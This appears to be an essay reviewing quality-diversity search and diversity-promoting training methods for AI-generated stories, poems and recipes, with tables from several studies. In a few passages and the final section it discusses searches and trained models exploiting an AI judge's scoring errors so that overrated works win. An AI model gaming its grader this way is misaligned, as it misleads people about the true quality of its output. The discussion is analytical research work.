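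As intended, the archive let the search build on programs that a champion-only rule would have dropped. In four of the seven runs, the final winner descended from a version that was not the best when the archive stored it. But the search didn't end up with a faster program, so finding a weak ancestor behind a good result doesn't show that another route would have been worse.

The archive had the highest median gain after 8 and 16 jobs, but the champion method had overtaken it by job 40. This trend runs against the idea that variety helps more in longer runs, though 48 jobs may be too few to tell.

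The axes are a more plausible explanation. Chen described each version by averaging the vectors of all its code files, so an edit to two or three files barely changed the average. Chen magnified these small differences before dividing the space into cells, but didn't test whether they separated different approaches to the problem. The final archives filled only 9 to 12 of their 64 cells.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 30 search designs on 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem with more than 3.1 million model outputs. For each combination, every design had the same number of outputs per run. The baseline always revised the best program found so far.

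No design was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest design revised the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons, but with so many designs tested, one could easily do that well by chance (p = 0.68 after correction). Designs modelled on OpenEvolve, an open-source system that includes MAP-Elites and islands, came last. They beat the baseline on a majority of combinations in only 3% of comparisons.

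That result doesn't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites, because Gupta and colleagues added it together with a feature that shows the language model several earlier programs for inspiration. They used MAP-Elites to keep those examples varied. Still, the full designs often did worse on circle packing, the same kind of problem on which MAP-Elites did better in CodeEvolve. CodeEvolve also beat OpenEvolve on most problems although both use MAP-Elites and islands, so other details of a system matter too.

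I put more weight on the larger comparison and Chen's experiment than on the CodeEvolve result, because those two use the simple baseline that someone would consider instead of an archive. Together they give little reason to expect an archive to improve the single best program. They don't rule out that an archive can help, and Chen cites a proof that MAP-Elites has an advantage on two classes of combinatorial problem.

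### How far the program results apply to creative work

These experiments measured only the best program, so they don't measure an archive's value to an editor who wants a western as well as a comedy. A search that returns one story can't give that editor both, however good the story is. If Chen's result carried over to stories, keeping an archive would lower the quality of the best one only a little, but the result comes from one experiment on one compression library.

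For someone who wants a single story, the value of variety depends largely on whether early scores mislead the search. In the hard maze they did, and variety helped a great deal. In Gupta and colleagues' problems, a run's best score halfway through predicted its final score well, with correlations above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a run's best score can't fall, but it suggests that these problems were less deceptive than the maze.

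Fiction may contain both kinds of problem. Polishing sentences is probably like speeding up a compression library, since most edits either help right away or don't help at all. Changing the narrator could spoil three scenes before it improves the story, and a search that always edits the best version so far would reject the first draft with the new narrator. Picbreeder suggests that images can be deceptive in this way, but none of these experiments with programs tested whether stories can be.

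Creative scores are also less reliable. A single score that is too high by chance can make a weak story the champion, and the same error can occur separately in every cell of an archive. The program results therefore may not predict which method unreliable scores would harm more.

An editor can test this by giving both methods the same number of model calls. One keeps an archive, and the other revises the best draft so far, perhaps going back to an earlier draft one time in five. Readers who don't know which method produced which story then compare each method's best story.

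Gupta and colleagues also offer a way to avoid choosing a method in advance. They started 12 runs with various designs, then cut them to 5, 2 and finally 1 based on their scores so far. This procedure averaged 85.75% across the problems, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline with the same total budget. It relies on early scores being informative, so it would be a poor choice for a problem like the maze.

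All of these tests assume that the winners can be ranked. If one search returns a horror story and the other a romance, and nothing settles which is better, readers can't say which search found the better single work. They can still compare the archive's best horror story with the best one found by a search that spent its whole budget on horror.

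## Language models as authors and judges in the search

In MAP-Elites, a language model can rewrite the elite stories and score and label the results, so the search can run without anyone reading the drafts. In each round, the model writes a new story based on an elite. A judge, which may be the same model, rates the new story with one call and classifies it on each axis with a separate call. The search then keeps or rejects the story as usual. With two axes, each round takes four calls, whereas an editor who wants a western could request one with a single call. The search is only worth running if it finds stories that a list of such requests wouldn't.

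### How QDAIF writes and judges

This approach goes back to QDAIF, the method from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023). QDAIF starts its archive with three hand-written examples of different kinds. To get a new text, it lists a few existing ones under a phrase such as "Here is a random example of" and lets the model continue with another. The model only has to continue a pattern, so it doesn't need to be trained to follow instructions.

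To score quality, QDAIF asks the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a high-quality story on the requested topic, and turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1. Two stories that would both get a "yes" can then be ranked if, for example, one scores 0.90 and the other 0.97. But the score measures the judge's confidence that a story passes, which isn't quite the same as how good the story is. A plain story with no obvious flaws may outscore a better but riskier one.

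The main experiments used a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It wrote opinions about eating vegetables, which the judge placed on a scale from negative to positive, and short stories about a spy and a politician. The archive arranged the stories by genre, from romance to horror, by ending, from happy to tragic, or by both. It had 20 cells for one axis and 100 for two. The researchers compared methods by QD-score, the sum of quality scores of all elites in the archive, so the maximum was 20 with one axis and 100 with two.

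Each method generated 2,000 texts in each of five runs. The four main comparison methods differed from QDAIF in which examples they showed the model: the same three hand-written texts every time, those three in shuffled order, texts from everything generated so far, or texts from the 100 that the judge had scored highest. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD-score than all four on every task. Selecting examples for quality alone did not significantly improve on showing the same three texts every time, and it was often worse on the romance-to-horror task.

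QDAIF had an advantage here because it was the only one of the five that selected texts by the cells that the QD-score counts. A version of novelty search that used the same axes came closer to matching it. With a minimum quality score added, this version caught up with QDAIF late in the run on the two-axis task, although its results varied more between runs.

### What readers made of the texts

The researchers also had people rate five texts per method on each of the three single-axis tasks. The raters were co-authors and colleagues who didn't know which method had produced each text. Two people gave each text a mark from 1 to 5 and labelled its kind, such as romance, horror or neither. The human QD-score is the sum of the average marks for each kind the raters found, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

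| Examples shown to the model | Human QD-score | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Elites from the archive (QDAIF) | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| The same three every time | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| The same three, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.500 |
| Best 100 so far | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Everything written so far | 0.606 | 3.300 |

QDAIF's lead of 0.005 over the fixed prompt is far too small to be meaningful with only 15 texts per method. People rated the fixed prompt's texts higher, but its total was no higher, probably because its sets lacked one of the kinds or had only weak examples of it.

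The fixed prompt also had help from the judge, which had sorted all 2,000 of its texts into the same cells, and the raters saw only elites from those cells. It therefore represents a sensible alternative to search, which is to generate many texts, sort them and keep the best of each kind. However, the ratings used only three categories, so they couldn't show any benefit from QDAIF filling more of the 20 cells. They also left out the two-axis task, where the archive was hardest to fill.

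The judge's labels matched a person's 73% of the time, as often as two people's labels matched each other. The QD-score was less reliable than the labels because it did not reflect differences in quality that people noticed. On the romance-to-horror task, a 70-billion-parameter model raised the average mark from 3.43 to 4.03, but its QD-score was lower than the small model's.

When the archive started from the model's own texts instead of hand-written examples, the human QD-score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average mark from 3.900 to 2.233. The computed scores were similar in both cases, probably because the search had found texts that scored well with the judge without being good. An editor who tries this method should therefore write a few good examples first.

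### Poems by genre and tone

For poetry, the researchers used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to both write and judge the poems. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 scored each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD-score was 250. Because GPT-4 follows instructions, the researchers could simply prompt it to turn a stored poem into an excellent new one with a different genre and tone.

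| Method, 200 attempts each | QD-score |
|---|---|
| Ask for a poem | 76 |
| Rewrite the same starting poem | 99 |
| Rewrite poems from the archive (QDAIF) | 130 |

If the stored poems averaged 8 out of 10, a score of 130 would mean about 16 filled cells, while 76 would mean nine or ten. The search found more kinds of poem but left some cells empty, including cells for limericks. The instruction asked for a different genre without naming one, so GPT-4 could keep choosing genres other than limericks.

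The obvious fix is to name the genre and tone in the prompt. In a guided version of the search, the researchers picked a random combination for each rewrite. They got about the same QD-score by asking GPT-4 for a new poem in a random genre and tone each time, with no parent poem. With 200 attempts and 25 cells, each combination gets about eight tries, and the archive keeps the best poem from each. The guided search did better only with an older version of GPT-4.

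For an editor, this matters more than the difference between 130 and 76, because anyone who can define the 25 cells can also ask for a poem to fit each one. Rewriting is still useful for keeping some of the parent's imagery in the new poems, which would suit a poet who wants 25 treatments of one idea. But the poet could also skip the search and ask for poems based on the original, first a dark limerick, then a romantic sonnet, and so on. The experiment didn't include that option.

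### Evolving prompts instead of texts

Later systems also search over the model's input. In a method that Guo and colleagues published in May 2026, each story in the archive has its own "soft prompt" of eight artificial tokens. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers that the model processes as if it were a word. The search evolves these 32,768 numbers and leaves the model, Llama-3-70B, unchanged.

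The search can make small random changes to the numbers, or blend two parents' prompts and ask the model to combine their stories. It can also target a neglected part of the archive by trying small changes in eight random directions, measuring how each affects the story's descriptors, and using the results to move the prompt towards that part.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 300 story prompts, with a stated budget of 500 attempts and 30 runs. GPT-4 scored the stories for coherence, fluency and relevance. In the table, coverage is the share of cells filled. The QD-score divided by coverage is proportional to the average quality of the elites.

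| Method | QD-score | Coverage | QD-score ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 36.4 | 0.26 | 140 |
| QDAIF | 44.8 | 0.37 | 121 |
| Evolved soft prompts | 63.3 | 0.52 | 122 |

The new method outperforms QDAIF because it fills more cells. The average elite is about equally good in both. Ordinary sampling has the best elites on average, perhaps because it fills only the easy cells.

The methods may also have used very different numbers of model calls. The new method makes a targeted change in 35% of its attempts, and each change takes nine extra calls, which adds about 1,575 calls over 500 attempts. But the published table, which covers a programming task with the same number of attempts, lists 590 calls for the new method and 620 for QDAIF. If the new method works as described, it used more than three times as many calls as QDAIF.

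GPT-4's scores agreed well with 300 human ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but nobody compared the stories that the different methods produced. None of the competing methods used prompts that named the kind of story wanted. Three of the five axes were sentiment, formality and reading level, so a fair baseline would have been a list of prompts such as "a gloomy, formal story for a ten-year-old".

### Evolving a set of system prompts

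In *One Model, Many Modes* (November 2026), Chen, He and colleagues evolve system prompts, the standing written instructions that a model reads before the user's request. Their method, SEPO, builds a set of ten prompts and uses one at random for each response. An editor can reuse the set for later briefs, whereas QDAIF's archive holds stories for only one brief.

SEPO builds the set one prompt at a time. A language model proposes candidates by revising earlier prompts, and SEPO rejects those whose responses fall below a quality threshold. From the rest, it adds the prompt farthest from its nearest neighbour among the prompts already chosen and the default instruction. Distance means how differently two prompts make the model respond, based on its word probabilities in short trial responses. The procedure resembles novelty search with a minimum quality standard, applied to prompts. It uses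 up to 640 model calls to propose prompts, plus the trial responses.

The researchers tested SEPO on three small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and four sets of tasks that included creative writing and mathematics. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored their output from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
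| Keep asking for something different in one conversation | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten system prompts without a search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Novelty is the distance from the responses to the repeated request, so the first row scores 1.00 almost by definition. The ten unsearched prompts give about two-thirds of SEPO's gain in diversity, with better quality. On the 8-billion-parameter model, asking for something different gave the highest diversity on three of the four sets of tasks, though usually with lower quality than SEPO.

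Chen and colleagues also made a closer comparison on 95 open-ended requests. They first counted the responses that were both good and novel, with at least 3 for each.

| How the ten prompts were chosen | Good and novel, 1.7B model | Good and novel, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a search | 35.5% | 60.9% |
| Best ten of 640, chosen by their wording | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Best ten of 640, chosen by the responses they produce | 51.5% | 65.8% |
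| SEPO, which also revises the prompts | 48.1% | 56.9% |

Writing many prompts and choosing among them by their effects worked better than evolving them. Revision made the ten responses to a request more different from each other, but partly by including weak ones. When the researchers stopped counting diversity that involved a response with quality below 3, SEPO no longer beat the ten unsearched prompts on the smaller model and did worse than them on the larger one.

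The study has no human ratings, and its diversity scores depend on the judge. Gemini scored the diversity of SEPO's responses 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than four other judges did. However, SEPO's prompts can transfer to other models. Ten prompts found with the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised diversity on a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.28 points and lowered quality by only 0.11.

### Letting the model write the list

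An editor who can't name the kinds of work in advance can ask a model to list them. In May 2026, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten tested this in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were eight-sentence stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, and slogans. The model listed five broad directions in one call and then wrote 30 works in each.

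The strongest competing methods generated 150 works, then prompted the model with two or three at a time for replacements that differed from those shown. This resembles one round of evolutionary search without selection. The table shows how much each approach increased the average distance between works, compared with 150 separate requests. Both approaches also included an instruction to make the work stand out.

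| Model | Five listed directions | Best result from rewriting in groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.253 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.128 |

With GPT-5.4, listing used 1.61 times as many tokens as separate requests, and rewriting in threes used 3.71 times as many. Even without a list, telling the model to stand out from other likely responses increased the average distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and improved the automatic quality scores. It used about 10% more tokens.

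Rewriting in threes scored better on quality than listing for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. It also left fewer near-duplicates, which makes sense because 30 works in one direction can end up similar. More directions with fewer works in each might help, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested only five. They didn't test an archive search or collect human ratings.

*Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (Farmer, November 2026) used a much longer list. The model gpt-oss-120b named 100 concepts for a recipe book in one call, then wrote ten recipes for each. The study compared this approach with two others. The simpler one made 1,000 separate requests, each with a different meaningless code. The other wrote 1,000 recipes in sequence, showing the model all the earlier titles and telling it not to repeat them.

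Farmer measured variety by comparing the results with 168 recipes by people. A human recipe counted as covered if a generated one was at least as close to it as its fifth-nearest human recipe. Recipes from the listed concepts covered 47.0% of the human recipes, those from the growing list of titles 35.1% and those from the separate requests 13.1%. The concept method needed only 104 calls because most calls returned ten recipes.

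Farmer set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word every time. This removes most of the normal variety between separate requests, so 13.1% is probably too pessimistic. On average, concept-guided recipes were also farther from their nearest human recipe than recipes from either competing method were. That could mean they were more original or that they were worse, and nobody scored or cooked the recipes. The study ran each method once and didn't include an archive search.

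### When to search and when to list

Whether to request a particular kind of story directly or search for it depends partly on how often each approach produces it. If nine out of ten requests for a dark limerick yield one, a search can hardly help to fill that cell, though it might still improve the poem. But suppose only one request in 50 yields a story with 35% dialogue and an unusually calm ending. If rewriting a story from a neighbouring cell works one time in five, the search needs a tenth as many attempts on average. The older version of GPT-4 may likewise have produced some of the 25 kinds of poem more often by rewriting than by direct request.

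Search also has an advantage when the kinds have no names. QDHF learns its axes from judgments of similarity, so nobody can write a request for one of its cells in advance. Once the search has found the elites, an editor can look at them, notice what two neighbouring cells have in common and ask for more of it.

A third possible advantage is that the search revises works repeatedly and keeps the improvements. The experiments don't isolate this effect, because the poems requested directly were never revised. A fair baseline would use the same number of model calls to revise the best draft of each kind, and the program experiments give little reason to expect an archive to outperform it.

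If the editor can name the kinds of work they want and the model can write them on request, a list of those kinds is a better starting point than an archive search. The evidence for this is thin, since only the poetry experiment compared the two directly, and GPT-4 was its only judge. None of the studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably follow such requests more reliably. That would favour lists further.

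The two approaches are also easy to combine. An editor with 81 combinations of genre, tone and style could request ten stories for each, then have a judge sort the 810 stories into cells by their actual genre, tone and style rather than the requested ones. Most cells should then hold a usable story. The editor can use half the remaining calls to fill the empty and weak cells with further direct requests and half to fill them by rewriting stories from neighbouring cells, then continue with whichever method works better.

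## Training a model to give varied answers

Searches and lists of kinds work around mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few typical outputs where many would be acceptable. The editor has to repeat these methods for every new brief. Training can change the model itself, but ordinary reward training contributes to mode collapse even when the reward is accurate.

### Why reward training narrows a model

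Reward training optimises a model for the average score of what it writes. If stories A and B both score 11, a model that always writes A averages 11, and so does a model that writes each half the time. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting all the probability on one of several equal scorers is therefore an optimal solution. If B scored 10.9, always writing A would be the only optimal solution.

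Training also tends to favour whichever good answer the model already writes most. For example, a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer might write A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. If A and B score 1 and C scores 0, the average score is 0.8. The standard training step changes each answer's number by its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which gives +0.12 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for C. B's number rises only a third as much as A's, despite their equal scores, because the model writes B less often.

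Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Under this penalty, two answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, but small differences in score can still become large differences in probability. With β = 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e⁵, or about 150. A larger β would preserve more variety, but it would also keep the model closer to the original, which serves people's preferences less well.

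The scores may add their own bias. If people comparing two stories tend to pick the more familiar one, a reward learned from their choices will favour familiar stories, and training will magnify that preference too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) credits the researchers behind Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, with showing that biases in preference data reduce diversity.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that preference training can reduce variety even when the reward doesn't favor any valid answer over another. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and gave a reward of 1 for any correctly formatted answer. When asked for 10,000 people before this training, the model gave about 1,100 different values per attribute in 4,551 valid answers. After ordinary preference training on fresh samples, it gave only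 about 850, even though the number of valid answers rose to nearly 10,000.

### Evidence of sameness

*Forty Shades of Blue* shows six answers from Qwen3-8B to a request for a well-received book, and all six are *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The 2025 "Artificial Hivemind" study, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that answers to open-ended requests were strongly similar, whether they came from the same model or from different ones. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) cites that study for the point that larger models have the same problem.

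*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Making the models' word choices more random led to nonsense.

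The sameness carries over to people who work with AI. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that works made with AI were more similar across users. The effect was stronger for tasks with a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than for open ones, such as finding uses for a paperclip. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores are normally distributed, a score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time. The effect is small in any one comparison but could matter when millions of people use similar models. Some evidence, from only a few studies, suggests that it persists after people stop using AI.

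*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied style in over 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, the variation in writing complexity fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. However, it was already falling in the abstracts, and the amount of AI use in news did not significantly predict later declines. A controlled test gives more convincing evidence of AI's effect. The researchers had three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The rewrites kept the meaning but usually reduced the variation in complexity, by 21% to 50% where the change was significant.

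None of these comparisons separates the effect of reward training from the effect of the overlapping collections of text the models learned from. The before-and-after experiments are better evidence that reward training is the cause.

### DivPO and rare good answers

Ordinary preference training often takes several answers to a request and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest. DivPO, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only how that pair is chosen. It pools the answers near the top score and those near the bottom, then trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in the top pool over the most typical one in the bottom pool.

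Suppose the six stories are answers to one request, scored by their plain totals, and the model writes horror most often and comedy least often. The totals run from 8 to 11. If each pool covers 40% of that range, the top pool holds A, B and C, and the bottom pool holds D, E and F. DivPO picks C over E, so training moves the model towards comedy and away from weak horror. An ordinary pair would be A or B over D, which would train the model away from its only western.

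The width of the pools determines how much quality is risked for variety. Rarity can be measured by an answer's low probability under the model, its unusual words, or a language model's assessment.

In the test with invented people, DivPO raised the average share of different values to 54%, compared with 9% for ordinary preference training, and quality scores were similar. In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With pools covering 30% of the range, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than those from ordinary preference training but scored 6.4% lower.

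The gain was much smaller for whole stories. The untrained Llama model turned the word lists into one-paragraph stories, 16 for each title. Each set of 16 contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO's lists and 708 with the ordinary lists, a gain of 15%. Counting words can't show whether the plots differ.

### DARLING and repeated answers

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards a model for both variety and quality. It builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a request and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. A trained classifier identifies which answers mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by a diversity score, which is based on the share of the other answers that differ from it.

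In one of their examples, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two rely on the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other jokes each have a diversity of 1. If the pun jokes score 9 for quality and the others score 7, multiplying quality by diversity gives each pun joke 6 and each of the others 7, so the repetition cancels the pun jokes' lead in quality.

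This removes the tie between A and B. If a share p of a large batch is like A and the rest is like B, each A story differs from a share 1 − p of the batch, and each B story differs from a share p. When both have a quality of 11, A receives a reward of 11(1 − p) and B receives 11p, so training settles at an even split. If B's quality is only 10, training settles at p = 11/21, or about 52% A, whereas training on quality alone would eliminate B. This calculation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model.

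The multiplication works only if quality scores are positive. If a bad answer scored −2, it would earn −2 when unique and −1.33 when repeated, so the rule would favour repeating it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 10,000 ordinary user requests. The first column counts different answers to the same request, and the second gives creative writing ratings from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

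| Training | Different answers | Writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 5.28 | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |

For this model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, became more varied, going from 2.95 different answers to 4.26. However, the classifier used for the first column was trained on the same human labels as the classifier in DARLING's reward, which favours DARLING. The writing rating is a more independent result.

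Some of the gain came from removing a step in GRPO, which normally subtracts the batch average from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If eight stories score between 7.0 and 7.1, that division makes trivial differences large. Removing it raised the count from 3.35 to 5.49 with the diversity reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 without it. Adding the diversity and quality rewards together gave 5.23, so the way they were combined mattered less.

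### MoDA's quality gate and numbered roles

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026), starts each request with a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". The numbers have no meaning at first, but during training the model answers the same request in six roles, and each answer earns a reward for differing from the others. The model therefore learns to do something different under each number. Without a role, it gives a single ordinary answer.

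An answer earns a diversity reward only if it passes a quality gate. To set the gate for a request, MoDA scores five answers from the original model and computes

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If those answers score 4, 5, 6, 6 and 9 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 5.5. An answer that passes is rewarded with its distance from the nearest other answer, multiplied by a weight of 100. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from a small language model's vectors. The table gives invented figures for four roles asked to name a shade of blue.

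| Role | Answer | Quality | Distance to nearest | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | navy | 8 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 2 | navy blue | 7 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | turquoise | 6 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 4 | the smell of rain | 3 | 0.40 | 0 |

The gate keeps role 4 from being rewarded for nonsense. Measuring each answer's distance to only its nearest neighbor shows that the two navy answers are nearly the same. Average distance can hide this, because one distant answer raises the average for all the others. If turquoise is 0.15 from both navy answers and the smell of rain is 0.40 from every other answer, each navy answer has an average distance of 0.19, not far below turquoise's 0.23.

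Every answer also earns a quality reward, but this reward is capped, so it probably counts for less than diversity once an answer passes the gate. Penalties for excessive length, switching languages and bad formatting discourage some easy ways of making answers differ.

MoDA gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. The original Qwen3-8B gave 18, and String Seed of Thought, which prompts a model to generate a random string and use it to vary its answer, gave 16. The next table compares training methods on Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Embedding diversity is the average distance between the vectors of answers to the same request. Infinite-Chat and NoveltyBench are sets of open-ended requests, and the last column covers subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.

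| Method | Infinite-Chat diversity | NoveltyBench diversity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 0.224 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, MoDA's training data | 0.203 | 0.281 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, its own training data | 0.185 | 0.335 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.470 | 73.2% |

MoDA's lead over DivPO on Infinite-Chat, 0.482 to 0.274, may be overstated because MoDA's reward uses the same kind of distance as the test. The lead shrinks when a separate model judges whether two answers really differ, with MoDA scoring 0.472, DivPO 0.410 and the original 0.400. In the paper's comparison of MoDA's variants, MoDA also scores only 0.257 on embedding diversity, below DivPO, and the paper doesn't explain why. The variants trained for two passes through the data instead of four, so the lead may depend on longer training. On a fourth test, proposing follow-up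 research papers, DivPO's answers were more varied than MoDA's (0.233 to 0.176).

The paper also gives no quality score for the Infinite-Chat answers themselves, and instead reports general accuracy in the last column. MoDA did best on NoveltyBench, which does score the answers. With reasoning switched on, however, its diversity rose to 0.800 while its quality score was 3.39, against 4.90 for the original model, so some of that variety may have come from worse answers.

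The examples are mixed too. The original model repeated one book, while MoDA's six roles named six different ones, but four of those six titles contain "night" or "midnight". When asked for a rum cocktail, one role suggested a mojito and the other five suggested drinks with names like "Midnight Mallard". Someone planning a party might prefer the original model's piña colada, though that model also suggested margaritas, which normally contain tequila.

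The gate seems necessary. A version rewarded only for diversity scored 0.993 on it, but its general accuracy when using roles fell to 10.7%. Giving an untrained model the numbered roles barely raised its diversity, to 0.145.

### Variety without a reward for the set

CreativeInstruct, published in August 2026, trains a model without a set-level reward. It starts from the observation that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually gives more varied answers than the version trained to follow instructions. Sahu and colleagues generated answers to 4,000 writing requests by switching between the two models word by word. The base model mostly supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the instructed model supplied punctuation and more predictable words. They marked the base model's passages with opening and closing tags, then trained the instructed model on 12,000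 of these texts. It learned to insert the tags itself, so only that model has to run afterwards.

The stories' structures became more varied for all five models tested, as measured by a language model that compared their characters and events. Relevance to the request fell for all five, for instance from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5 for Llama-3.1-8B. People judged CreativeInstruct's text more creative than the ordinary instructed model's in 70.3% of comparisons, but a story can seem more creative partly because it strays from the request.

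Verbalized Sampling needs no training. It asks the model for several possible answers and a probability for each. If a model sets nine out of ten stories in a lighthouse, ten separate requests will mostly return lighthouses. A single request for five settings with probabilities should also bring up less likely ones, which the editor can then choose from. This resembles asking a model to list directions before writing, which worked well for Ibrahim and colleagues.

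*Forty Shades of Blue* did not test Verbalized Sampling against MoDA, and its poor results for String Seed of Thought are weak evidence about Verbalized Sampling, which works differently. Prompts alone can help people write varied stories. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) used ten AI personas to produce 300 plots, and access to the plots did not reduce the variety of participants' stories compared with writing unaided.

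Prompting is the sensible first step, since it also works on models whose weights are private. One MoDA run of two passes took about 24 hours on four high-end processors. Training makes more sense for someone who will reuse the model for many briefs.

### Set rewards compared with quality-diversity search

DivPO and MoDA work much like novelty search with a minimum standard, because they count an answer's difference from other answers only if the answer is good enough. MoDA's diversity reward is the novelty formula with k = 1, applied to one batch. DARLING instead lets quality and difference trade off against each other.

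These methods lack a lasting archive. Training compares each answer with a handful of others and then discards them all, leaving only the changes to the model. Six MoDA roles that always gave the same six shades of blue could receive a high diversity reward in every batch, although 100 answers would contain only six shades. Comparing answers with an archive would reveal the repeats and allow a seventh shade to be rewarded. DARLING doesn't assign roles, so spreading answers over more kinds always increases the expected diversity, but by less each time. With n equally common kinds, the expected diversity is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.875 for eight kinds and 0.9875 for eighty.

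The roles also don't correspond to named kinds. Role 4 isn't reserved for westerns, and no role is guaranteed to write one, so an editor who needs a western still has to ask for it or sort the output afterwards. A model trained for variety could be used as the author in a MAP-Elites search, where its range could help fill the cells and the archive would store what it had written.

DivPO, DARLING and MoDA still need a scalar quality score, which the model may learn to exploit. DivPO and MoDA depend less on the exact score because they use it mainly to decide which answers are good enough. That suits partly ordered value, because A and B can both pass without anyone ranking them. But every answer to a request must meet the same standard. If the request is simply for a story and the threshold is 9, D fails with its total of 8 and gets no credit for being the only western, whereas MAP-Elites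 would keep it.

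## When works win by fooling the judge

MAP-Elites keeps D only if the judge labels it a western and scores no other western higher. If the judge makes a mistake, the wrong story can take the cell. These mistakes don't cancel out over a long search, because each cell keeps its highest scorer so far, and a story is more likely to score highest if the judge has overrated it.

Suppose D deserves its total of 8, and the search produces a western that deserves 7. If the judge overrates the new story by 2 points, it scores 9 and replaces D. The measured QD-score, which is the sum of the elites' scores, rises by 1 while the true quality of the archive falls by 1. In the standard algorithm, the measured QD-score cannot fall, because the search only fills empty cells or replaces an elite with a higher-scoring story. A rising QD-score is therefore weak evidence that the stories are getting better.

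### How much luck adds to a score

To see the size of the effect, suppose 2,000 stories are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. Any differences between the scores then come from the judge's errors. The table shows how much the average elite's score exceeds its true quality if the stories are spread evenly over the cells.

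| Cells | Scores per cell | Inflation of each elite | Inflation of the QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.9 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.6 | 564 |

A search for one best work overrates the winner by about 3.4 points. In a search with 100 cells, luck adds only 1.9 points to each elite's score, but all 100 elites are overrated.

An elite with a lucky score is also hard to replace. After 20 equally good stories, another of the same quality has a 1 in 21 chance of getting the highest score. Even a story that is truly one point better than the rest has about a 22% chance of replacing the elite.

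Real stories differ in quality, so selecting by score partly selects for quality. If true quality varies as much as the judge's errors do, luck accounts for about half of an elite's score lead over the average story in its cell. If the errors vary only half as much as quality, luck accounts for a fifth of the lead. Luck's share probably grows late in a search, when many stories in a cell are rewrites of the same few elites and differ less in quality.

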